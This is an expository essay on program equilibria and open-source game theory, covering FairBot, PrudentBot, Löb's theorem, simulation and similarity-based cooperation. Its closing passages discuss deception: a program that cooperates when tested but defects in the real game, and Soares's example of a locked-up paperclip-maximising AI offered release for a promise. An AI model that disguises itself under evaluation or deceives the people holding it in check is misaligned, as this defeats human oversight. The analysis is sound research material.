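Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove this, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Because each program's condition depends on the other's, it can seem that both proof searches will fail and both programs will defect. Critch says that he has seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists face this question without hints, and that all of them, like him, got it wrong at first.

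By Löb's theorem, a sound system of axioms such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can also prove P itself. For example, if Peano arithmetic could prove "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5", it could also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. The theorem is usually used to show what a system cannot prove about its own reliability, but Slepnev used it to show that a proof exists.

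Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. "Provable" means provable in Peano arithmetic, and Peano arithmetic can itself prove each of these lines:

1. If A is provable, then B is true, and if B is provable, then A is true. This is just the definition of the two programs.
2. If A and B are both provable, then A and B are both true. This follows from line 1.
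3. If the combined statement "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
4. If "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true. This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as P.

Since Peano arithmetic proves A and proves B, each program finds the proof it is searching for and cooperates.

Line 4 makes mutual cooperation what Filan calls a self-fulfilling prophecy, in that if there is a proof that both programs will cooperate, they will. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. Neither program has to work through the circular chain of predictions or cooperate first in the hope that the other will follow.

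This argument does not use the payoffs, and "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in it. If two programs each defect when they can prove that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperate, they will defect against each other. The proof is the same five lines with the labels swapped. To get cooperation, the programmer has to write the program so that it searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one.

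Barasz and colleagues call a program *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. FairBot is unexploitable as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium. Whatever Bill submits against Rose's FairBot, either both programs cooperate and he gets 2, or FairBot defects and he gets at most 1.

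FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself that contain extra comments or are written in another programming language. The two versions can cooperate while searching for proofs in different formal systems, if those systems have enough in common.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it can prove that the program will cooperate. Such a program is equivalent to Soares's rock with "cooperate" written on it. In the running example, FairBot gets 2 by cooperating with it but would have gotten 3 by defecting.

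Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this loss. It cooperates only if it finds two proofs, one that its opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot and another that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes both. These are the payoffs that each program earns in the running example:

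| Program | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector | Against its own copy | Against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-only program | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The question about a third party is essential. Barasz and colleagues proved that a program of this general type that considers only how its opponent treats it cannot both defect against unconditional cooperators and cooperate with FairBot.

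The second proof also needs a slightly stronger set of axioms. To show that FairBot defects against an unconditional defector, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot won't find a proof that the defector cooperates. But if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that the defector cooperates, and FairBot's search would succeed. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds that consistency as an axiom for its second search.

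PrudentBot does better than FairBot against the opponents in the table, but not against every opponent. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) includes a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. It cooperates with FairBot but not with PrudentBot, and PrudentBot defects too. With the running example's payoffs, FairBot would get 2 against this program and PrudentBot would get 1. Bill faced the same problem when other players could see how he treated rocks. Whether FairBot or PrudentBot is better depends on which opponents are common, and Barasz and colleagues found several obstacles to defining a best program in any useful sense.

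### Proofs of limited length

Nobody can run FairBot as described, because no general procedure can determine whether a statement has a proof. Critch therefore has it search only for proofs of at most k characters. If k is very small, two such programs find no proof and defect. Even if k is large, the argument from Löb's theorem doesn't establish that they cooperate, because it shows only that a proof exists, and that proof might be longer than k.

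Critch closes this gap with a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose the formal system can prove, for all k at once, that p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, where f grows fast enough. Then the system can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. Two FairBots with large enough limits therefore cooperate, even if their limits differ. The result covers any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof that the opponent will cooperate, provided they allow longer proofs for opponents with longer code.

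The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. Searching through every proof up to a useful length is also impractical, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out mathematically how their programs would behave instead of running them. If Rose's program is a large neural network, Bill's may be unable to prove anything useful about it. Filan suggests treating the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs about another agent, but he isn't sure that anything like Löb's theorem holds for ordinary beliefs.

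PrudentBot is harder to adapt. One of its two proofs has to show that another program's search fails, and a proof that no short proof exists may itself be long. Duclaux and colleagues trace the difficulty to an open problem in logic about how long a proof a system needs to show that it can't prove a contradiction in n characters or fewer. If that proof is short enough, a PrudentBot that uses the same large limit for both searches cooperates with itself and with FairBot. If the proof doesn't fit within the limit, PrudentBot defects against both. In either case, it defects against an unconditional cooperator.

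### Simulating instead of proving

The most obvious way to predict a program is to run it. Bill could submit a program that runs Rose's and copies the result. This works if only one of them does it. If both do, Bill's program runs Rose's, which runs Bill's, and so on forever.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, breaks the loop with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the simulated opponent's move. He compares the program to tit for tat, the repeated-game strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, with each simulation serving as an earlier round.

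When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has probability ε of being the last. The chance of at least n levels is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the process ends with probability 1. If ε is 0.1, there are nine nested simulations on average and only a 0.5% chance of 50 or more. The innermost program cooperates, the one that ran it copies that choice, and so on back to the actual players, so both always cooperate.

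Whether this is an equilibrium depends on ε. Suppose Rose submits Oesterheld's program, and Bill submits one that cooperates with it with probability p. Rose's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. With the running example's cost of 1 and benefit of 2, Bill's expected payoff is therefore

1 − p + 2[ε + (1 − ε)p] = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If ε is below 1/2, this rises with p, so Bill does best by always cooperating. At 1/2 he is indifferent, and above it he should defect. So the program is in equilibrium with itself when ε is above 0 and at most 1/2. The earlier threshold rule gives the same answer, since the sensitivity of Rose's choice to Bill's is 1 − ε and must be at least c/b. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, c/b is 1/3, so ε can be as high as 2/3.

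Unlike FairBot, this program is slightly exploitable. If ε is 0.1, an unconditional defector averages 1.2 against it, while the program averages 0.9. A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the simulations longer, averaging 99 levels when ε is 0.01. The program's great advantage is that it can predict an opponent too complicated to prove anything about, as long as it can run the opponent's code.

### More players and shared randomness

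With three players, this method may never finish running. If each program simulates both of the others whenever it doesn't cooperate outright, every simulation can start two more. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) calculate in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that when ε is below 1/2, the process ends with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), or one in nine if ε is 0.1.

They avoid this by having each program first use a sequence of random numbers to draw a position in an imaginary repeated game. A program in position 1 acts immediately, while one in position 5 simulates the players in positions 1 to 4 and responds to what they do. It controls their positions by giving them shortened versions of its own random sequence. Each simulated player has an earlier position than the program simulating it, so the process must end. The programs also need to store results they have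 already computed, because otherwise their expected running time is infinite when ε is small.

Cooper and colleagues prove that if these programs share their randomness, as if all the players had watched the same coin tosses, they can sustain almost every outcome that Tennenholtz's copy-only programs can. Specifically, they can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could hold her to. Without shared randomness, the programs cannot sustain some of these outcomes.

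Their example has three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects can run off with 14 and leave the cooperators with nothing, though at most two can succeed at once. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, but a lawyer can stop a thief only if two pirates hire one, in which case everyone gets 9.

Suppose the first pirate's program uses its random numbers to defect three-quarters of the time. The other two programs can each detect this in simulation, but without shared randomness they detect it independently. Each responds at most three-quarters of the time, so both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time. The first pirate then averages 10.75. If the others respond by defecting instead, she still averages about 10.66. Both averages are higher than the 10 she would get by cooperating, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium. With shared randomness, the other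 two can respond together, and cooperation is stable.

Cooper and colleagues show that no other program that works purely by simulation can solve the pirates' problem without shared randomness. But the problem doesn't arise in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's act. In those games, independent randomness is enough to sustain any achievable payoffs that are strictly better for everyone than the minimum. The running example, with its fixed cost and benefit, is one of these games.

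### Do different cooperators cooperate with each other?

The copy-only program fails because two people who both want to cooperate may write it differently. FairBot and Oesterheld's simulating program would have a milder form of the same problem if each cooperated only with programs of its own type.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that any two of these four programs cooperate with each other: FairBot, PrudentBot, Oesterheld's own simulating program, and a variant of FairBot that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will too". Each such pair is a program equilibrium if ε is low enough. The copy-only program cooperates with none of the four.

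FairBot's game against the simulating program is much like a game against itself, because the program copies it. A short proof shows that the two cooperate. If FairBot can prove that the simulating program cooperates, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does the simulating program, either outright or by copying. So if the simulating program provably cooperates, it does cooperate, and Löb's theorem supplies the proof that FairBot needs.

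PrudentBot requires its opponent to defect against an unconditional defector, but the simulating program cooperates even then with probability ε. If PrudentBot required defection with certainty, it would defect against the simulating program. Oesterheld therefore lowers this requirement to a defection probability of at least θ, for some θ no higher than 1 − ε.

Programs that sound cooperative don't always cooperate with each other, however. Critch calls FairBot with limited proofs DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its mirror image is CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection". In 2022, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell posed the open problem of what happens when the two play each other. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues proved that, when both have the same limit, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. In the running example, DUPOC would get 3 and CUPOD would get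 nothing.

Their argument relies on symmetry. They set up the formal system so that exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof always gives another valid proof of the same length. The same exchange turns DUPOC into CUPOD and CUPOD into DUPOC, so the two must make opposite choices when they play each other. DUPOC is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates while the other player defects, so DUPOC must defect and CUPOD must cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues checked this proof and the rest of their framework in the proof-checking language Lean.

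CUPOD does badly because it searches for proofs of the wrong thing. It never takes advantage of a cooperator, but DUPOC exploits it, and two CUPODs defect against each other for the reason given earlier. Another program defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". Critch, Dennis and Russell had stated that this program would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues show that it defects against everyone if the limit on its proof search is large enough. If the program proved the statement, it would defect, so "if I cooperate" would be false and the statement would be trivially true. By Löb's theorem, the program therefore finds a proof whatever its opponent does. This resembles the mistake that Soares and Fallenstein found in agents that reason about choices they provably won't make.

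Duclaux and colleagues also asked which programs would survive in competition. They took eight programs that can read each other in full, including FairBot, CUPOD, the two unconditional programs and four that simulate their opponents against simple ones. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1, so mutual cooperation earned 2 and mutual defection 0. The equilibria fell into three groups:

| Group | Chance of mutual cooperation | Payoff to each player |
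|---|---|---|
| Fully cooperative | 100% | 2 |
| Partly cooperative | 61% | 1.5 |
| Defecting | 0% | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit FairBot with probability at least 1/9, and FairBot is the only program that appears in all of these equilibria. A player who expects to meet FairBot some of the time has less to gain from exploiting the other programs.

They then simulated populations in which programs became more common when they earned more than average. From every random starting mix, the population ended in full cooperation. Sometimes only FairBot survived, but more often it coexisted with unconditional cooperators and the program that checks how its opponents treat those cooperators. When they changed the set of programs or assumed a different answer to the open question about proof lengths, at least 95% of populations still reached full cooperation. They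 chose each set of programs by hand, however, so a population with different programs might behave differently. They also studied programs that see only part of their opponent, which makes cooperation harder to sustain.

### What functional decision theory adds

None of these programs follows FDT. FairBot applies a fixed rule that somebody else chose, without comparing payoffs or considering what would happen if its output were different. This example shows that two agents who predict each other can settle on cooperation, but not that FDT would lead them to cooperate.

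A CDT agent can choose the same rule, because the program it submits causally affects the other program, which reads the code and responds to it. If Bill expects Rose to submit FairBot, submitting FairBot causes her program to cooperate and gets him 2, while submitting an unconditional defector gets him 1. CDT and FDT both recommend that he submit FairBot, or another program that Rose's can prove will cooperate. Critch says that causal decision theory is inadequate for describing how algorithms compete when they can read each other's code. That may be true of an algorithm that applies CDT after its opponent has read it, but CDT works well for choosing which algorithm to submit.

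CDT and FDT recommend different choices when Bill is himself the program instead of someone who submits one. In this case he is an artificial agent, and Rose's FairBot has already read his code when he chooses. If he follows CDT, he reasons that nothing he does can change what FairBot has read, so he defects. FairBot can't prove that he will cooperate, since he won't, so it defects too. If he follows FDT, he treats the result of FairBot's search for a proof as depending on the output of his decision procedure. He expects a payoff of 2 if that output is "cooperate" and 1 if it is "defect", so he cooperates. This assumes that FairBot can find a proof about his whole decision procedure, which is likely to be much harder than finding one about another FairBot.

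A CDT agent can get the same result by adopting a cooperative rule before anyone reads his code. Unlike an FDT agent, though, he has to foresee the situation and be able to bind himself to the rule.

FDT can also make a difference when there are several equilibria, but it adds little to the choice between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Against an unconditional defector, FairBot does no worse than another unconditional defector would. A CDT agent who thinks Rose might submit FairBot therefore already has a reason to submit it too, unless he expects to meet many unconditional cooperators.

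The choice is harder when each player wants more than an equal share. Bill might submit a program that cooperates 60% of the time if Rose's program always cooperates, and otherwise defects. If she gives in, he gets 2.4. If she makes the same demand, both programs defect and each player gets 1. Under CDT, Bill holds Rose's program fixed when he compares his options, so he makes the demand if he is confident enough that she will give in. Under FDT, if he believes she is choosing her program by the same reasoning, he should expect her to make any demand he makes. He then does better with FairBot, which gets them 2 each. If Rose reasons differently, her program doesn't depend on his decision, and FDT gives him no more reason than CDT does to demand less.

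## Cooperation when the other party can be only partly read

The programs that Barasz and colleagues designed cooperate only when they can prove something about their opponent. Bill can rarely prove anything about Rose. At best, he can say that she will probably cooperate, or that she is probably one of a few kinds of player. Such evidence may still give him reason to cooperate, but only if deciding to defect would change what Rose can see of him.

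### Copying a probability

Suppose each player's program can look up the exact probability that the other will cooperate. Theorists model this with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions such as "is the probability that this program cooperates above 1/2?", even when that program consults the device itself. If the probability is exactly 1/2, the device may answer at random. This allows a consistent outcome even when Bill copies Rose and Rose does the opposite of what he does, since both can cooperate with probability 1/2.

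If two programs each cooperate with exactly the probability that the other does, that shared probability could be anything from 0, which is mutual defection, to 1. A program called NicerBot removes this ambiguity by cooperating with a probability that is a small amount ε higher than its opponent's, up to a maximum of 1. Two NicerBots can't both stay below 1, since each would have to be more likely to cooperate than the other, so they both cooperate for certain.

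Bill can exploit this generosity. Suppose Rose submits NicerBot with ε = 0.1, and Bill submits a program that cooperates with probability p. If Rose's program cooperates with probability q, Bill's expected payoff in the running example is 1 − p + 2q. When p is at most 0.9, q is p + 0.1, so he gets 1.2 + p and gains by cooperating more. When p is above 0.9, q stays at 1, so he gets 3 − p and gains by cooperating less. He does best at p = 0.9, where he gets 2.1 and Rose gets 1.8. If he also submitted NicerBot, he would get only 2. NicerBot is therefore not a best response to itself, so two NicerBots are not a program equilibrium.

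Oesterheld's simulating program avoids this problem with a small change to the formula. It cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, which reaches 1 only when p does, so Rose is less than certain to cooperate whenever Bill is. But like NicerBot, it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, which PrudentBot would exploit.

A more ambitious fix gives each program a chain of predictions, written as a string of Cs and Ds. The first letter is a prediction of what the opponent will do. The second is what the opponent predicts the program will do, the third is what the opponent thinks the program predicts, and so on. To find a game's result, theorists start one program with an empty chain and note its choice. The other program receives that choice as its prediction and responds, the first program then receives both letters, and the process continues forever. Each player's probability of cooperating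 is how often their program cooperates in the long run.

In this setting, a version of FairBot cooperates when the chain is empty and otherwise copies the first letter. Two copies playing each other produce an endless run of Cs. This FairBot never cooperates more often than its opponent, so an opponent who cooperates with probability p gets at most 1 − p + 2p, or 1 + p. Bill therefore does best by always cooperating with it. A version of PrudentBot defects if the chain begins C, D, C, which means that the opponent will cooperate even though it predicts that PrudentBot will defect. This PrudentBot exploits unconditional cooperators and still cooperates with itself and with the new FairBot.

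The repair has serious limits. The result can depend on how the programs treat an empty chain, which never occurs in the actual game. Two programs that copy the first letter but defect on an empty chain will always defect against each other. It is also unclear where real players would get these chains. If Bill's program has to compute them, Rose could submit a program that copies on every finite chain but defects on an infinite one. One critic points out that Bill would then need a proof that her program reads only a limited way down the chain. If the two programs can prove that about each other, they might as well prove that they will both cooperate.

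Another draft proposal keeps FairBot's logical structure but replaces proof with confidence. Each agent cooperates if it is confident enough in the statement "if we are all confident that everyone will cooperate, then everyone will". A probabilistic relative of Löb's theorem implies that they all cooperate, even if they require different levels of confidence. But the result depends on a system of probabilities that gives probability 1 to everything it can prove. Such a system can't represent a player who is unsure what a program will do because she hasn't finished working it out, which is the usual situation when an opponent is complicated.

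### One number for likeness

Players may be able to cooperate with far less information than these proposals assume. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each policy receives only a single number, which measures how different the two players' policies are, usually with some random error. A simple policy cooperates if the number is at or below some threshold and defects otherwise.

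Suppose Bill and Rose submit policies of this kind, and each policy sees the gap between their two thresholds plus an error. The errors are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is zero and the error never exceeds the threshold, so both always cooperate. The table shows what happens if Rose keeps her threshold at 1 and Bill lowers his:

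| Bill's threshold | Bill cooperates | Rose cooperates | Bill's payoff (running example) | Bill's payoff if T, R, P, S are 4, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 0% | 25% | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

If Bill lowers his threshold by 0.1, his policy becomes stricter by 0.1, and the gap that both policies take as input also grows by 0.1. His probability of cooperating therefore falls by 20 percentage points and Rose's by 10. The sensitivity of her choice to his is 1/2, which equals the ratio of cost to benefit in the running example, so he neither gains nor loses. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the required sensitivity is 1/3, so lowering his threshold by any amount leaves him worse off. Raising it above Rose's does not help him either, because that makes the policies less alike without making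 him defect more.

With this kind of error, any shared threshold above 0 and up to 1 is an equilibrium in both games. The players might settle on 0.3 and each cooperate 30% of the time. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

The shape of the error distribution matters more than the size of the errors. If every error were ten times larger, the players could use thresholds ten times higher and get the same results. But Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the errors follow a bell curve, with small errors more common than large ones, the shared threshold in the running example can be no higher than the peak of the curve. Each player therefore cooperates at most half the time and gets at most 1.5. At a higher threshold, Bill would gain by defecting more often, because Rose's cooperation would not fall enough to offset his gain.

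### What likeness can replace

A single number measuring how much two players' policies differ can support essentially the same outcomes as full access to each other's code. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any outcome that gives each player at least the minimum the other could hold them to, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. Tennenholtz found essentially the same range for programs that read each other in full. The measure needs only two values: 0 if both players submit the policies designed for that outcome, and 1 if either submits anything else. Those policies play the actions that produce the outcome when the measure is 0 and punish the other player when it is 1.

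The theorem allows the measure to be designed for a particular equilibrium, and such a measure may have little to do with similarity. In the running example, one such measure supports an equilibrium where Bill always cooperates and Rose cooperates only two-thirds of the time, so he gets 1.33 and she gets 2.33. This measure has to give 0 for their two different policies and 1 for two exact copies of Bill's. The theorem therefore shows that one number can carry enough information, but not that an ordinary measure of similarity will.

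A second theorem uses more natural measures. The measure must treat the players symmetrically, and no policy may look more similar to a given policy than an exact copy does. A large difference must also reveal little, so that a player who looks as different as possible could be doing almost anything. The game must be symmetric too, and each player's payoff must be a sum of separate contributions from the two players' acts, as in the running example. Under these conditions, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium for which no other equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other.

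A player who gets less can often improve his position by submitting a copy of the other's policy. This helps with the problem of unequal demands that arises when programs can read each other in full. If Rose submits a policy that cooperates only 60% of the time with an opponent who always cooperates, the two policies will differ on a natural measure of similarity. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee full cooperation or rule out mutual defection.

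CDT is enough for the people who submit the policies, as in the case of programs that read each other's code. FDT would matter only if Bill were the policy and had to choose after the number appeared.

### Learning to use the signal

An equilibrium is of little use if players can't find it. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether neural networks could do so in a more complicated prisoner's dilemma. "Cooperate" and "defect" were two functions, each with ten inputs and three outputs, and a network cooperated to the extent that its outputs resembled the first function rather than the second. Each player scored −1 if both cooperated and −5 if both defected. Cooperating lowered a player's own score by 1 and raised the other's by 5, so a sensitivity of 0.2 was enough to make it worthwhile. Each network received a measure of how much the two networks' outputs differed on a set of test inputs, plus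 some random error.

The two networks took turns improving their play against each other. When they started from random settings, they generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs. A network has no reason to cooperate with similar opponents unless its opponent already does so, and it is very unlikely to discover this policy by chance.

The researchers then added a preparatory stage in which each network trained to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. The networks learned to cooperate when the difference was small and to defect when it was large. After this preparation, 26 of 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all runs was −2.77, and the two players' payoffs typically differed by only 0.04. The networks cooperated almost fully at the end of the preparation but quickly became less cooperative when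 they began to adapt to each other.

These results show that cooperation based on similarity can survive further learning by self-interested players. They give less reason to think that it will arise unaided, because the preparation taught the networks the kind of policy they needed. A different method, in which each network anticipates how its opponent will learn, sometimes led to cooperation without preparation, but often failed when only the random starting values changed. The random opponents were also easy to tell apart from copies, while a trained defector might look much more like a cooperator.

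### Beliefs about the other program

A similarity score compares the players with each other. Bill might instead have evidence about what sort of program Rose has submitted. In a November 2026 paper, Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a *belief*, a list of the programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each.

A *transparency map* determines which belief a program receives. For each program that Rose might submit, the map specifies the probabilities given to Bill's program. With full transparency, the map gives probability 1 to the program she submitted. With no transparency, it gives the same probabilities whatever she submits, and choosing a program amounts to choosing whether to cooperate.

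Programs such as FairBot also need a rule for acting on a belief about which opponent they face. For each possible opponent, the program works out whether it would cooperate if it were certain of facing that opponent. It then adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with and cooperates if the total is at least α, its *caution level*.

For example, suppose Bill's FairBot receives a belief that assigns 70% probability to Rose's program being another FairBot, 20% to an unconditional cooperator and 10% to an unconditional defector. It would cooperate with the first two, which total 90%, so it cooperates if α is 0.8 but defects if α is 1. With α at 0.8, FairBot can be exploited, because Rose might have submitted the defector.

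### When a change of behaviour doesn't show

Partial information helps only if it reveals something about what a player will do. Suppose Rose can see which language Bill's program is written in, but he can write cooperative and uncooperative programs in every language. She can't tell from the language whether his program will cooperate, so her seeing it gives him no reason to write one that does.

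Duclaux and colleagues state this as a theorem. They say a player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program he might submit and any belief it might receive, he could get either action by submitting another program that his opponent can't tell from the first. If both players have undetectable deviations, and each submits a single program instead of choosing one at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect.

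Suppose Bill's program cooperated in some equilibrium. He could replace it with one that looks the same to Rose's program but defects when it receives the same belief about her. Rose's program would receive the same belief as before, so it would act the same way. Bill would gain 1 in the running example, so the original pair could not have been an equilibrium. The same argument applies to Rose. That leaves mutual defection, which is always an equilibrium because two unconditional defectors defect whatever beliefs they receive.

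A signal doesn't help predict a player's choice if he can send it whatever he plans to do. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, each player picks one of 100 tags and a rule for responding to the other's tag. Players can use any tag with any rule, so both defect in every equilibrium. A player can also deliberately disguise himself during a test. If Bill's program can tell the test from the real game, it can cooperate in the test and defect in the game.

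The theorem rules out reciprocity as a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't rule out correlation, because the test for an equilibrium holds the other player's program fixed. In the twin dilemma, FDT recommends cooperating even though neither twin sees anything of the other and each could defect undetected. But if Bill thinks Rose reasons differently from him, FDT gives the same result as the theorem, because what she sees doesn't depend on his decision.

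The condition is also strict, since it requires *every* program to have an uncooperative look-alike. The theorem doesn't cover cases where Bill can hide some changes but not others.

### How much transparency is enough

Duclaux and colleagues studied those intermediate cases using the same eight programs and the same payoffs (3, 2, 0 and −1) as in their comparison under full transparency. They varied how much each program could learn about its opponent. In one set of maps, programs were easier to confuse if they behaved alike against the eight opponents, and in the other, if their code had a similar structure.

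Transparency here is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Before the signal, the opponent is equally likely to be any of the eight programs. A transparency of 0.48 leaves about as much uncertainty as if the opponent were equally likely to be any of three programs.

For each caution level they found a sharp threshold. At a caution level of 0.8 in the first set of maps, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome when transparency is 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation also becomes an equilibrium, and it remains one at every higher level tested. These are the lowest levels at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

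| Caution level | Signals about behaviour | Signals about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more transparency before they can cooperate, and programs that demand certainty need to identify their opponent exactly. These transparency thresholds also determined the outcome in simulated populations where successful programs became more common. At or above the threshold, every population reached full cooperation. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycled without settling and mutual cooperation occurred about 20% of the time. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium throughout, so transparency did not guarantee cooperation.

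Part of this pattern comes from how the model is built. Each program switches from defecting to cooperating at a fixed cutoff, so small changes in belief have no effect unless they cross it. The maps also give every program some probability unless transparency is complete, so a FairBot with a caution level of 1 cannot rule out an unconditional defector before then. It might be able to cooperate without full transparency if the signal excluded every defector but left the cooperative programs indistinguishable.

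The exact figures also depend on the choice of eight programs and on the unresolved question about proof lengths. If the answer is the opposite of the one assumed here, programs can still cooperate fully at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, full cooperation also becomes possible in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps between them.

### Weak predictors and impartial agents

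In all of these models, each player cares only about their own payoff. Paul Christiano, one of FairBot's designers, argues that weak prediction can support cooperation between people who also care about something besides themselves, even if they don't care about each other.

Suppose Rose knows only a few facts about Bill, such as that he tends to overthink things, and these facts fit 1,000 people equally well. Each is playing the running example against someone like Rose, who is more likely to cooperate with players she expects to cooperate. She can't tell the 1,000 apart, so she estimates each one's probability of cooperating as the proportion of the group that cooperates. If Bill alone switches from defecting to cooperating, that proportion rises by 0.001. The rise adds only 0.002 to his expected payoff, while cooperating lowers it by 1.

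But each of the other 999 people also gains 0.002. Their opponents can't distinguish them from Bill either, so his cooperation makes all of them look slightly more trustworthy. The total gain to the group is 2. If Bill cares about everyone in the group as much as he cares about himself, he should cooperate. The size of the group doesn't matter, because in a larger group each person gains less but more people gain.

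Christiano's fuller calculation also allows for correlation between the decisions of people in the group. Let C be how much more likely a given member is to cooperate if Bill does, and let K be how much Bill values that member's payoff compared with his own. Both are 1 for Bill himself. Writing E for the average over the group, he should cooperate if

E[C] × E[K] × b > E[C × K] × c

The left-hand side multiplies the two averages because the benefit is spread over the whole group, whatever each member does. On the right, the cost falls only on those who cooperate along with Bill. The table gives the total benefit and cost, as Bill values them, for a group of 1,000:

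| How much Bill values each other member's payoff | Correlation with each other member | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

In the last row, Bill cares very little about the others and their decisions are only weakly linked to his, but his concern and that link are together just enough to justify cooperation. The argument weakens if the people who decide as he does are also the ones he cares about most, because they give something up by cooperating while much of the benefit goes to people who matter less to him.

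The other players also have to count in Bill's decision. If 1,000 such games actually take place, an EDT agent can count all the players. If Bill is the only one who ever plays, the other 999 are people who might have been in his place. An updateless agent can still give them weight because he chooses his policy before taking account of who he is, but an agent who has already taken account of that has much less reason to do so.

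Christiano thinks the least secure step is the assumption that Rose's beliefs about the group are well calibrated. He needs her estimate of the proportion who cooperate to rise by one percentage point whenever the actual proportion does. As with a single player, an accurate estimate isn't enough to ensure this. Rose might have learned from old records that 70% of people who overthink things cooperate, and 70% of the current group might happen to cooperate too. Her estimate would then be accurate, but it would still be 70% if Bill and everyone who reasons like him decided differently.

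The argument can still hold if this assumption partly fails. Suppose Rose's estimate moves by only a fraction λ of any change in the group, and she acts on it with probability r. For a fully impartial Bill, the benefit is λrb, so he should cooperate if λr is greater than c/b. In the running example, if r is 0.7, λ has to be above about 0.71. Rose may therefore know very little about Bill in particular, but her beliefs about people like him have to follow their present reasoning closely. Someone who relies on old records or a fixed stereotype doesn't meet that condition.

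She might also use a cutoff, as the programs with caution levels do, and cooperate whenever she thinks that at least 80% of the group will. One more cooperator then usually changes nothing, but occasionally he brings the group up to the cutoff, and opponents like her cooperate with all 1,000. If Bill has no idea how close the group is to the cutoff, this small chance of a large effect can be worth as much as a certain small effect, as with a single vote in a large election. But if he knows that 95% of the group already cooperate, his own cooperation gains them nothing.

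## Deception and unequal powers of prediction

In the models of partial transparency, a fixed rule determines what Rose can learn about Bill. In practice, Bill can often influence what she learns by explaining his reasoning, hiding part of it or practising looking honest. If Rose cooperates only with people she expects to cooperate, Bill has a reason to be such a person and to let her see it. He has a stronger reason to fool her, because in the running example he gets 2 if they both cooperate and 3 if she cooperates and he defects.

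### Soares's argument

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares relies on this difference to argue against the hope that a powerful AI system would spare something for humanity merely because it follows a theory like FDT. In his example, people have locked up a system that cares only about making paperclips, and they offer to release it if it will later hand over half the universe.

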